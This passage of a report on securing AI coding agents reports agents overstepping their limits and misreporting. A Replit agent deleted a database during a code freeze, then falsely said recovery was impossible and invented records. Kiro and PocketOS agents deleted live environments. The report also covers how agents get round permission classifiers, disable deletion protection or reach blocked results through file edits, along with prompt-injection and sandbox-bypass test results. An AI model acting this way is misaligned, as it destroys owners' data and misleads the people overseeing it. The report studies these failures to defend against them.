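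The sandbox around the agent mattered because it stopped attacks from bypassing the broker. All ten attacks that tried to do so succeeded without the sandbox, and none succeeded with it. The two attacks that defeated the full design both sent a secret to a permitted address in a form that the broker's check for secrets didn't detect. Cowork's allowlist had a similar weakness.

The simulated reviewer took no action on the 14 held attacks, so they have neither failed nor succeeded yet. If a real reviewer approved them all, 16 of the 74 attacks would succeed instead of 2.

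Commey also reproduced ten incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist stopped none, and adding the command sandbox stopped four. The full design blocked seven and held the other three.

This protection reduced what the agent could do. The agent completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight requests for approval, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Some of the failed tasks required one program to start another, as many build tools do. The protection delayed a simple request by only about 4 milliseconds.

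The percentages aren't reliable estimates of miss rates for real attacks. Commey designed the system and wrote the attacks, which were fixed scripts on one small project on a Mac, and the command sandbox only approximated real products. He found eight flaws in the system while building and reviewing it, and says that adding attacks kept revealing new gaps. The ranking of the configurations is more convincing than the numbers, because there is a clear reason why each one did better than the last.

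### Which limits products include

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven agents as it stood in July 2026. Their isolation varies widely:

| Product | Isolation from the rest of the computer |
|---|---|
| Codex | Operating-system sandbox on Linux, macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | Operating-system sandbox on the same three systems, or a container |
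| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox, which the user has to switch on |
| OpenHands | Containers, or workspaces on another machine |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | A choice of containers or an operating-system sandbox |
| Hermes | Containers or remote machines; none if it runs locally |
| Aider, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode, Pi | None built in |

A product can therefore be well known or large and still lack a sandbox. Hermes and OpenCode are among the biggest programs in the comparison. OpenCode relies on permission rules, which determine whether a command may run but don't confine it once it is running.

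Pi's developers deliberately left out isolation, arguing in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Commey's results for the command sandbox give some support to this argument, which is a reason to run Pi in a container or virtual machine. Users can also add a small virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox as an extension.

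Products limit access to files and networks better than they limit access to credentials. Kim and colleagues examined late-2025 versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands and found no credential management in any of them. Barbaste and colleagues report that by July 2026 Gemini CLI was removing likely passwords and tokens from environment variables, the named settings that a command receives when it starts. Credentials are often kept there, but the agent could still find a token in an ordinary file, like the one at PocketOS.

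## Approving an agent's actions

Even a well-confined agent can do harm with the files and services it needs for its work, so someone or something has to judge its individual actions. A company can arrange this in four main ways:

- A person approves each action before the agent takes it.
- A person approves a plan, and the agent carries it out without asking again.
- A classifier judges each action and blocks those it considers dangerous.
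- A second person has to agree before a change reaches the live system.

Claude Code started with the first and now relies mostly on the third. Anthropic calls its classifier system auto mode and on 14 August 2026 made it the default for new sessions on several plans. By November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

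### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading. That figure alone is weak evidence, because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of them. The higher rejection rate for plans better supports Anthropic's interpretation, although people may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger.

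*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among people reviewing code written by GitHub Copilot. People who reviewed code from several agents showed similar rises for each agent. Some reviewers may simply have learned which changes they could trust.

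Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly going wrong, but it would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

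*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, for example because the harmful command was inside a script whose contents the prompt didn't show.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

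Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes three groups of actions. Tools that only read or search run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because version control lets the user review them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

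The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier also lacks useful context. If the agent proposes cancelling a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

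A fast first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the action and can overrule it. Anthropic published error rates for both arrangements:

| Test in March 2026 | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
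| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage makes the classifier miss more commands it should block, because the program blocks a command only if both stages flag it, whereas with separate layers one flag is enough. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in return for fewer interruptions. If a company's agents sent 50,000 commands a year to the classifier, the second stage would cut wrongly blocked commands from 4,250 to 200.

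Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

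When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user. A limit is necessary because an agent can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, an agent with three attempts would succeed 43% of the time.

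### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

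The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, judging the same commands, stopped 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
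| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic didn't estimate how independent the two checks were, but this overlap makes it possible. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 14% of all the commands. Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore raise the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, and the pair would have caught 90.5%. The shortfall is probably too large to be chance, unless the study used only a few different commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many it used.

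Shared failures are the smaller part of the problem. Even with perfect independence, the testers would have added only 1.5 percentage points, because they stopped so few dangerous commands overall. By contrast, the classifier stopped 800 of the 910 commands that people approved (88%), so a company that relies on prompts alone would gain a great deal by adding a classifier.

These estimates are calculated from two separate sets of decisions. Nobody ran the two checks in series, and doing so might change how people behave. A person who knows that a classifier has already checked a command may review it less carefully, as Sagan feared, and add even less protection. But if the program sent people only the cases that the classifier flagged as doubtful, they would have fewer prompts to read and might judge them better.

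The study has other limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. Each saw only one planted command, so the results are weak evidence about people who repeatedly meet real dangers and learn from them. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether the user has consented to an action. Anthropic was also studying its own product, which it wanted to make the default.

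Only a very large bias would reverse a difference between 14% and 89%, though, so the classifier is probably better than people clicking through routine prompts. The study doesn't compare it with people who review carefully, for whom Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

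Testers did worse as they tired, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even when fresh. They may have already had a habit of approving, or may not have understood the commands.

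### Real sessions and outside attacks

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (about the level of deleting rows from a production database) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

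Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, or may have had settings that approved many commands without showing them. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's rate would look lower for that reason alone.

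Two outside organisations attacked the system at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This rate includes attacks that Apollo had already shared with Anthropic. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

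Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each attempted ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable Auto-review mode. This is good news for Claude Code's users, but it is hardly evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 attempts.

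The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attackers usually do better when they adapt to the system they are attacking. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but would "like to see more independent confirmation of this".

### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, reported much worse results. It used 128 requests written so that the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. While working on them, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

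Part of the reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which the classifier never checks. When the usual clean-up command wasn't available, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. A company can't predict its own miss rate without knowing how often its developers write ambiguous requests. The rate should be much lower when a developer names the exact database to delete than when they ask the agent to tidy up.

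A later comparison, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined harm that isn't visible in the command. It tested several approval systems on two sets of tasks, one with 682 ordinary requests that could lead to harm and another with 102 requests to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file.

| System | Harm on ordinary requests | Harm hidden in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
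| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper, which runs each command first | 6.7% | 7.8% |

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a working version of the trial run in the earlier example of complementary safeguards. It runs the command in an isolated copy, records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and shows a summary to a language model, which decides whether to keep the result. The summary made the model safer and also reduced the share of harmless commands it blocked in a matched set from 61.8% to 1.0%.

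The experiment tested auto mode with Anthropic's rules and program, but not Anthropic's models. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and the classifier ran on a small OpenAI model. The agent without approval also ran in different software, so the fairest comparison is between auto mode and a version of Caper that ran inside Claude Code with the same two models. The rate of hidden harm was 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper.

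Caper can't undo a message that has left the machine, so the trial has to run without normal network access. A malicious script could also run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later. Neither set of tasks included such an attack.

### Does the classifier share the agent's errors?

In March 2026, Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users could also choose that model as their agent. When they did, the same model proposed the actions and judged them.

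*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models report fewer risky actions when those actions appear earlier in the conversation as their own. The effect was weaker when the same model judged the action in a fresh conversation, and merely telling a model that it had written the action didn't cause the bias. A separate classifier with its own transcript should therefore avoid much of this bias.

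The model could still lack the same knowledge in both roles, and using another company's model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

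Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among current models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

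Suppose two classifiers each miss 8% of harmful commands and their misses are equally correlated. Both would miss 4.8% of harmful commands, compared with 0.64% if their misses were independent, and the second classifier would catch about 40% of what the first missed. The second would still be worth having if it were cheap to run and rarely blocked harmless commands. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, so they might block too much harmless work if used as classifiers.

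Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from judging a command, and none of these studies measured how often a classifier approves the agent's own mistakes. Anthropic's 52 actions come closest because Claude proposed them in real sessions, so the 17% already includes some errors that the agent and the classifier share. The testers' planted commands and the synthetic attacks don't test this, because the agent didn't choose them by mistake.

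Something outside both models can also cause them to make the same mistake. When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, they traced the programs' shared faults to a small number of weaknesses in the specification. An agent's specification is the user's request. If a developer asks an agent to delete "old branches" but means only the copies on one machine, the agent and the classifier may both misread the request in the same way, even if different companies made them.

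One reason to ask developers to approve plans is that they know what the request meant, and no classifier has that information. If a plan includes "delete the team's shared branches", the developer can correct the misunderstanding once, before any command runs. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, though it doesn't show how many harmful ones they catch.

Approving a plan doesn't prevent an agent from later taking actions outside it. The agent at PocketOS met an unexpected obstacle and decided to delete a volume that no sensible plan would have mentioned. A company that relies on plans therefore needs to check for departures from them. A classifier could compare each action with the approved plan, which would record consent more clearly than a few casual messages.

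### The Kiro outage and second-person approval

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working after a change involving Kiro, the company's coding agent. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026). Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

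Amazon published a correction saying that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The disruption affected only one service in one of 39 regions, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

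The two accounts differ more over blame than over the safeguards. The Financial Times reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In both accounts, an engineer's permissions let a destructive change reach a live service without a colleague's approval.

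Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, but didn't say whether Kiro had asked this time. The engineer may have approved the deletion or may have switched off the authorisation requests, and either would fit the evidence on approval fatigue. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention".

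After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. If the system enforces this rule, it addresses the weakness both accounts agree on. The earlier practice of getting a second approval failed because the permissions allowed the change without one. Separation of privilege would close that gap, because the live service itself would block the change until a colleague confirmed it. The Stack noted that Amazon hadn't said who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

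Amazon's retail business later took a similar step. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius, in which AI-assisted changes were one factor. Amazon again disputed AI's role. It told Nolan (*An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, 2026) that the meeting about the outages was routine, and it has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI hadn't caused it.

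A second reviewer helps only if they read the request. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". If a second person reviewed commands as the testers did, and the two people missed dangerous commands independently of each other, the pair would still stop only about 25% of them.

The second person should therefore see few requests, and should see what each one will change. If 200 of a company's 50,000 commands a year affect production, that person has about four to read each week. For a deletion, the request should name the live database and the number of records to be deleted. This information should come from the hosting service or a trial run, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

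## Undoing an agent's actions

Even a careful second reviewer will sometimes approve the wrong deletion. Whether the company can then undo it depends on what earlier state somebody kept and what else the action changed. The main ways of undoing an action, from the nearest to the agent to the furthest away, cover different things:

| Mechanism | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
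| Version control | Committed versions of a project's files | Uncommitted work, ignored files, databases |
| File checkpoints | Files that the agent changed with its editing tools | Changes from shell commands |
| Copy-on-write workspace | Everything in the copied folder | Anything outside it, including messages already sent |
| Database transaction | Changes to one database, until the commit | Committed changes, files, other services |
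| Delayed deletion | Deleted items, for a fixed period | Overwritten data |
| Compensating action | A state roughly like the earlier one | Whatever other people saw or did in the meantime |

### Version control and file checkpoints

Version control, usually the program Git, records a project's files each time someone commits them. If an agent ruins a committed file, one command restores the last good version. Git has no copy of uncommitted work, or of files on the project's ignore list, which often include passwords and local test databases. It normally keeps its history in a folder inside the project, so an agent that deletes the whole project also deletes that history. The history then survives only if another machine has a copy.

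Checkpoints save developers from having to commit constantly. Claude Code makes one at each prompt, so if the agent works for two hours on a single prompt, the developer can only go back to the start of those two hours. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

Anthropic warns that these checkpoints don't track changes from shell commands. If an agent edits three files with its editing tool and then deletes a fourth with a shell command, rewinding restores the three but not the fourth, which leaves the project in a state it was never in before. Agents use the shell often. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) counted 11,070 shell commands and 3,836 file edits in 52 real sessions, though many of the shell commands only read files.

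Rewinding usually doesn't undo work by subagents (helpers to which Claude Code delegates part of a task) or edits that a person or another session makes to other files. It also skips files that have a second name through a link. For those, Anthropic suggests editing the file by hand or asking Claude to reverse the change, though asking Claude makes the repair depend on the agent again.

Other products have similar gaps. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes checkpoints that track only changes made with three editing tools. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* lists the same gap for shell commands in another coding agent. Kiro discards its checkpoints when the session ends and doesn't track files outside the working folder. A developer can cover much of what these checkpoints miss by committing everything before the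 agent starts and copying the commit to another machine.

### One task as a transaction

A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. The idea comes from databases, but a program can apply it to an agent's whole task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to change how an online shop rounds its prices.

1. **Snapshot.** The program around the agent makes a copy-on-write copy of the project. The copy shares disk space with the original until a file changes, so it takes little time or room.
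2. **Act in isolation.** The agent edits 40 files and runs commands in the copy, while a sandbox keeps it away from the original.
3. **Verify.** The program runs the shop's tests and shows the developer what changed.
4. **Commit or roll back.** If the tests pass and the developer agrees, the program applies the changes to the original. Otherwise it throws the copy away.

This covers shell commands as well as edits, because both can change only the copy. Caper does something similar for a single command.

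Now suppose one of the tests places an order, and the shop's software emails a confirmation to a real customer. Another test fails, so the program discards the copy. The project is as it was, but the customer still has the email.

The program can prevent this by blocking network access until the commit, or by holding outgoing emails in a queue until then. A queue doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue, such as a bank's approval of a payment. Rolling back the files also won't recall emails sent after the commit.

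The transaction also relies on its verification to catch errors. If no test checks how the shop rounds a refund, the program may commit a version that gets refunds wrong.

### A sandbox that rolls back failed commands

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a sandbox that treats each command as a transaction. It runs read-only commands immediately and blocks known destructive commands, such as those that erase the whole disk. Before any other command, it copies the project folder. It restores the copy if the command reports an error and discards it if the command reports success.

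Yan tested ten scenarios, five ordinary and five involving errors, conflicts or destructive commands. In 80 attempts, the sandbox ran all 20 read-only commands, blocked all 20 destructive ones, rolled back all 20 failures and kept all 20 valid changes.

The rollback rule is weak because it relies on whether a command reports success. A command that deletes the project's source folder reports success if it deletes the folder. Unless the command is on the blocked list, the sandbox then accepts the deletion and discards the only copy that could reverse it. A script that rounds every price incorrectly would also report success. The sandbox therefore protects against commands that break halfway, such as a failed installation, but not against harmful commands that work as written. Keeping each copy for a day would help with these harmful commands, but it would use more disk space.

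The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Even if the 20 destructive commands had been a random sample of real ones, a sandbox that misses 14% of real destructive commands would have about a one in 20 chance of blocking all 20. Yan also designed both the sandbox and its tests, and used a model with about 26 million parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial coding agents have.

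Yan reports a 14.5% overhead, which doesn't match the timings. Installing a software package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Most of the extra 1.82 seconds was spent copying a 250-megabyte folder in full. If copying time grows in proportion to size, a folder ten times as large would add about 18 seconds to every command that needs a copy. Yan's storage supported copy-on-write, which would avoid most of that delay, but the prototype didn't use it.

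### Aegis OS

Zhao's Aegis OS treats a whole task as one transaction and uses copy-on-write. The agent works in its own copy of the files without permission prompts. When the agent tries to commit, Aegis combines its changes with any that other people or agents have made since, and can run a test command on the result. It then prompts a person to approve the commit and writes either all the changed files or none.

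Aegis copied a project of 1,000 files in 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, compared with 99 for the system's own copy-on-write command. On Linux, the ordinary copy command was faster than Aegis on all three file systems that Zhao tested (on one of them, it took 9.9 milliseconds and Aegis took 15.6). Aegis restored 200 damaged files on the Mac in 8.7 milliseconds. These delays hardly matter, because an agent's model often takes a second or more to respond.

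Approving commits rather than individual changes also means far fewer prompts. Zhao applied different rules to the logs of the 52 real sessions, which contained 28,087 tool calls. Asking before every change would have produced 14,974 prompts, and a basic version that asked at each commit would have produced 1,397. Aegis reduced this to 315 by letting a person grant a lease, which allows further commits for a set time, such as an hour. But nobody has to review most of the changes made during a lease, so part of the reduction comes from less review. All the sessions came from one organisation.

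Zhao then ran 80 attacks against Aegis, ten of each of eight kinds, and none succeeded on either Mac or Linux. A sandbox modelled on those in Codex and Claude Code let through 68 with network access and 48 without. The comparison favours Aegis, because at least 20 of the attacks test whether agents overwrite each other's work or leave a commit half finished, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't try to prevent. Zhao also used different versions of the first ten attacks for the two systems. Those against Aegis tried to write to files outside the project, which an ordinary sandbox would normally block, while those against the ordinary sandbox destroyed files inside the project.

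The most informative test switched off one component at a time and repeated all 80 attacks:

| Component switched off | Attacks that succeeded | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing |
| Operating-system sandbox | 30 | Writing outside the project, reading credentials, sending data out |
| Hiding of credential files | 10 | Reading credentials |
| Network limit | 10 | Sending data out |
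| Extra approval for files that run automatically | 10 | Planting harmful build scripts and similar files |
| Separation between organisations | 5 | Messages to another organisation's agents |
| Limits on where each secret can go | 10 | Misusing a secret or sending data to a permitted service |
| Merging of changes | 10 | Overwriting a colleague's edit |
| Checking all files before writing any | 10 | Half-finished commits |

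Zhao concludes that each component is necessary for the attacks it guards against, but acknowledges that the pattern is neat partly because each kind of attack was designed to target one component. The table also shows that Aegis has little depth. In seven of the eight categories, switching off one component let all ten attacks through, so no second safeguard was backing it up. The sandbox is a common cause of failure for three of these categories, because hiding credentials and limiting the network both rely on it.

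The separation between organisations was the exception. Five of those ten attacks tried to fetch another organisation's files, and the file store's own check blocked them after Zhao had switched off the main check. The other five sent messages, which had no second check, so Zhao added one.

Zhao also reports a mistake in the tests. An early version of the Linux sandbox accidentally hid the agent's workspace, which made the attacks on outside files and credentials fail and seemed to show that the safeguards worked. A harmless command that needed the workspace would have failed too, revealing the problem.

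Aegis can only roll back changes inside the copy. The copy normally leaves out Git's history and some large folders of build files and installed libraries, and Aegis keeps one compiler's cache elsewhere so that a rollback doesn't slow down the next build. The developer must also disable or intercept the agent's ordinary file and shell tools, which would otherwise change the original directly. If a person approves a commit containing harmful code and then runs that code outside Aegis, Aegis can't roll back the effects because the transaction has already ended.

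Yan and Zhao each built their own system and wrote the attacks used to test it, so neither study can give a miss rate for real incidents. Undoing an agent's actions is still difficult when several agents work on one project. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists transactions on shared program state as an open problem.

### Database transactions

Copying a folder doesn't protect a live database on another machine, but a database transaction can be rolled back before it commits. If an agent deletes 40,000 orders inside a transaction, other users normally still see the orders until the commit. Before then, a program can count the deleted rows, compare the total with the developer's estimate of about 40, and roll back the deletion.

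Rolling back a database transaction can undo an agent's changes, but only if the agent can't commit the transaction itself. The surrounding program should therefore hold the database connection and decide whether to commit. The choice of database also matters, because PostgreSQL can roll back the deletion of a whole table, while MySQL commits it immediately.

Transactions also need to be short, because an open one can prevent customers from changing the same records. A shop can't leave one open for an hour while a colleague reads the request. For a slower review, the agent can work on a copy of the database. Once a transaction is committed, it can't be rolled back, and the company needs delayed deletion or a backup to recover the data.

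### Delayed deletion and deletion protection

Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour hold on deleted volumes, helps when people notice a mistake after the deletion has been requested. Deletion protection is a preventive setting that makes a service refuse to delete an item until someone turns the setting off. An agent with broad permissions can defeat both.

| What the agent's token allows | What can go wrong |
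|---|---|
| Deleting items | The agent deletes the database, but the owner can restore it within the period |
| Deleting items and changing settings | The agent turns off the protection or shortens the period to zero, then deletes the database |
| Deleting items and emptying the store of deleted ones | The agent deletes the database and then the retained copy |
| Changing the data | The agent overwrites the records, which the service doesn't count as a deletion |

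An agent can remove the means of recovery without any malice. If it gets the error message "deletion protection is enabled" while trying to finish a clean-up, it may simply look for the setting and turn it off. An agent told to reduce storage costs has an obvious reason to empty a store of deleted databases.

Separation of privilege also helps with delayed deletion. The agent's token might allow it to delete items, while making a deletion final requires an administrator's login. If the service can't separate the two permissions, the company shouldn't count delayed deletion as a safeguard against that agent, just as it shouldn't count a backup when the agent has its password.

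Changing the retention period needs the same care. If shortening it from seven days to one also applies to items already deleted, a single request can permanently destroy data that was deleted five days ago and that the owner was about to restore. The service is safer if it applies the new period only to later deletions and emails a colleague about the change.

### Compensating actions

Some actions take effect outside the company's systems immediately, so the company cannot restore an earlier state and can only offset them with further actions. Yan gives the example of an agent that starts a cloud server and then fails a later check. Restoring local files leaves the server running, so the sandbox also has to send the cloud provider a shutdown request.

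The computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out a systematic way of doing this in 1987, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long job into steps T1, T2, T3 and so on, and gives each step a compensating action C1, C2, C3. If the job fails after the third step, the system runs

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

so that it offsets the most recent step first. Each step is a complete transaction of its own, so other people can see its effects before the job finishes.

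Suppose an agent moves an online shop to a new server. T1 starts the server, T2 sends customers' orders to it, and T3 emails customers about the move. The compensating actions undo these steps in reverse order. C3 emails a correction, C2 directs orders back to the old server, and C1 shuts down the new one. But customers may have placed orders after T2, and those orders exist only on the new server. Shutting it down would delete them, so C2 also has to copy them to the old server. Whoever writes the compensating actions has to consider what other people might do between the steps.

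A compensating action can also fail, because the service might be unavailable. The program should record each step before taking it, so that it can determine what to offset after a crash. It should also be able to repeat an action without harm, which is possible when shutting down a server but not when refunding a customer.

Compensating actions also require permissions. To offset creating a server, for example, the undo program has to delete it, which requires a token that can delete servers. The agent must not be able to read that token, and ideally the token works only on servers that the same job created.

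Sending a correction doesn't undo the first email to customers, so T3 should come last, after the company has checked that the new server works. That way, if an earlier step fails, the program has only reversible steps to undo.

### When the agent says that recovery is impossible

These mechanisms don't help an owner who doesn't know they exist. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a service where people create software by describing it to an agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing, and his company, SaaStr, says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent deleted the database anyway, including records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

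Lemkin asked whether he could roll back the deletion. The agent replied that he couldn't, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

The press coverage is less reliable than these first-hand accounts. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* repeated as fact the agent's claim that Replit had no rollback and everything was lost. Fortune (2025) wrote that Lemkin recovered the data "manually", although his post credits the rollback. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that he lost about 100 hours of work, whereas SaaStr gives that figure as the time he had spent before the deletion. heise online also called the project a demo app with real data, and The Stack similarly doubted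 that "production" was the right word.

According to PC Gamer, the agent answered that the deletion was irreversible because its command had dropped the database's tables. That may explain why a database transaction can't undo the deletion after the commit, but it doesn't prevent a service from restoring an earlier checkpoint. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes.

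SaaStr describes the false answer as deception, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. That is enough to explain the error, since a model without the documentation can still give a confident answer that happens to be wrong.

The SaaStr incident shows that recovery procedures shouldn't rely on an AI system's account of what can be restored. Wrongly reporting a good backup would be more dangerous than wrongly reporting none, because it could persuade someone to approve a deletion. After an incident, a person should stop the agent, note the time, and check the hosting service's own list of restore points or ask its support staff. Whoever runs the restore should then compare the result with records kept elsewhere. Counting the rows isn't enough, because fabricated records would be counted too. Lemkin reported that the agent had also created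 a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. The app had used one database for both development and live data. Replit began separating the two automatically and restricting the agent to development by default, which limits what it can delete. Replit also gave the agent access to the recovery documentation, which should improve its answers but doesn't limit what it can delete.

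Acting on a wrong answer can also use up the time available for a restore. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists checkpoint rollback for development databases and point-in-time restore for live ones, with seven days of history on its Core plan. An owner on that plan who believed the agent and spent eight days rebuilding the data by hand could no longer use point-in-time restore to recover it. Replit also offers daily full backups of live databases without the seven-day limit, but the owner has to turn them on before the deletion.

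## Keeping backups that survive the same failure

Turning on a backup in advance doesn't help if the deletion removes the backup as well. At PocketOS, one request removed both the database and the backups that the company could see. A backup is independent if nothing likely to destroy the database would also destroy the backup. In practice, this takes:

- separate storage, so that a failed disk or deleted volume doesn't take both copies
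- separate credentials, so that no token the agent can find opens the backup account
- separate deletion rules, so that deleting the database doesn't delete its backups as a side effect
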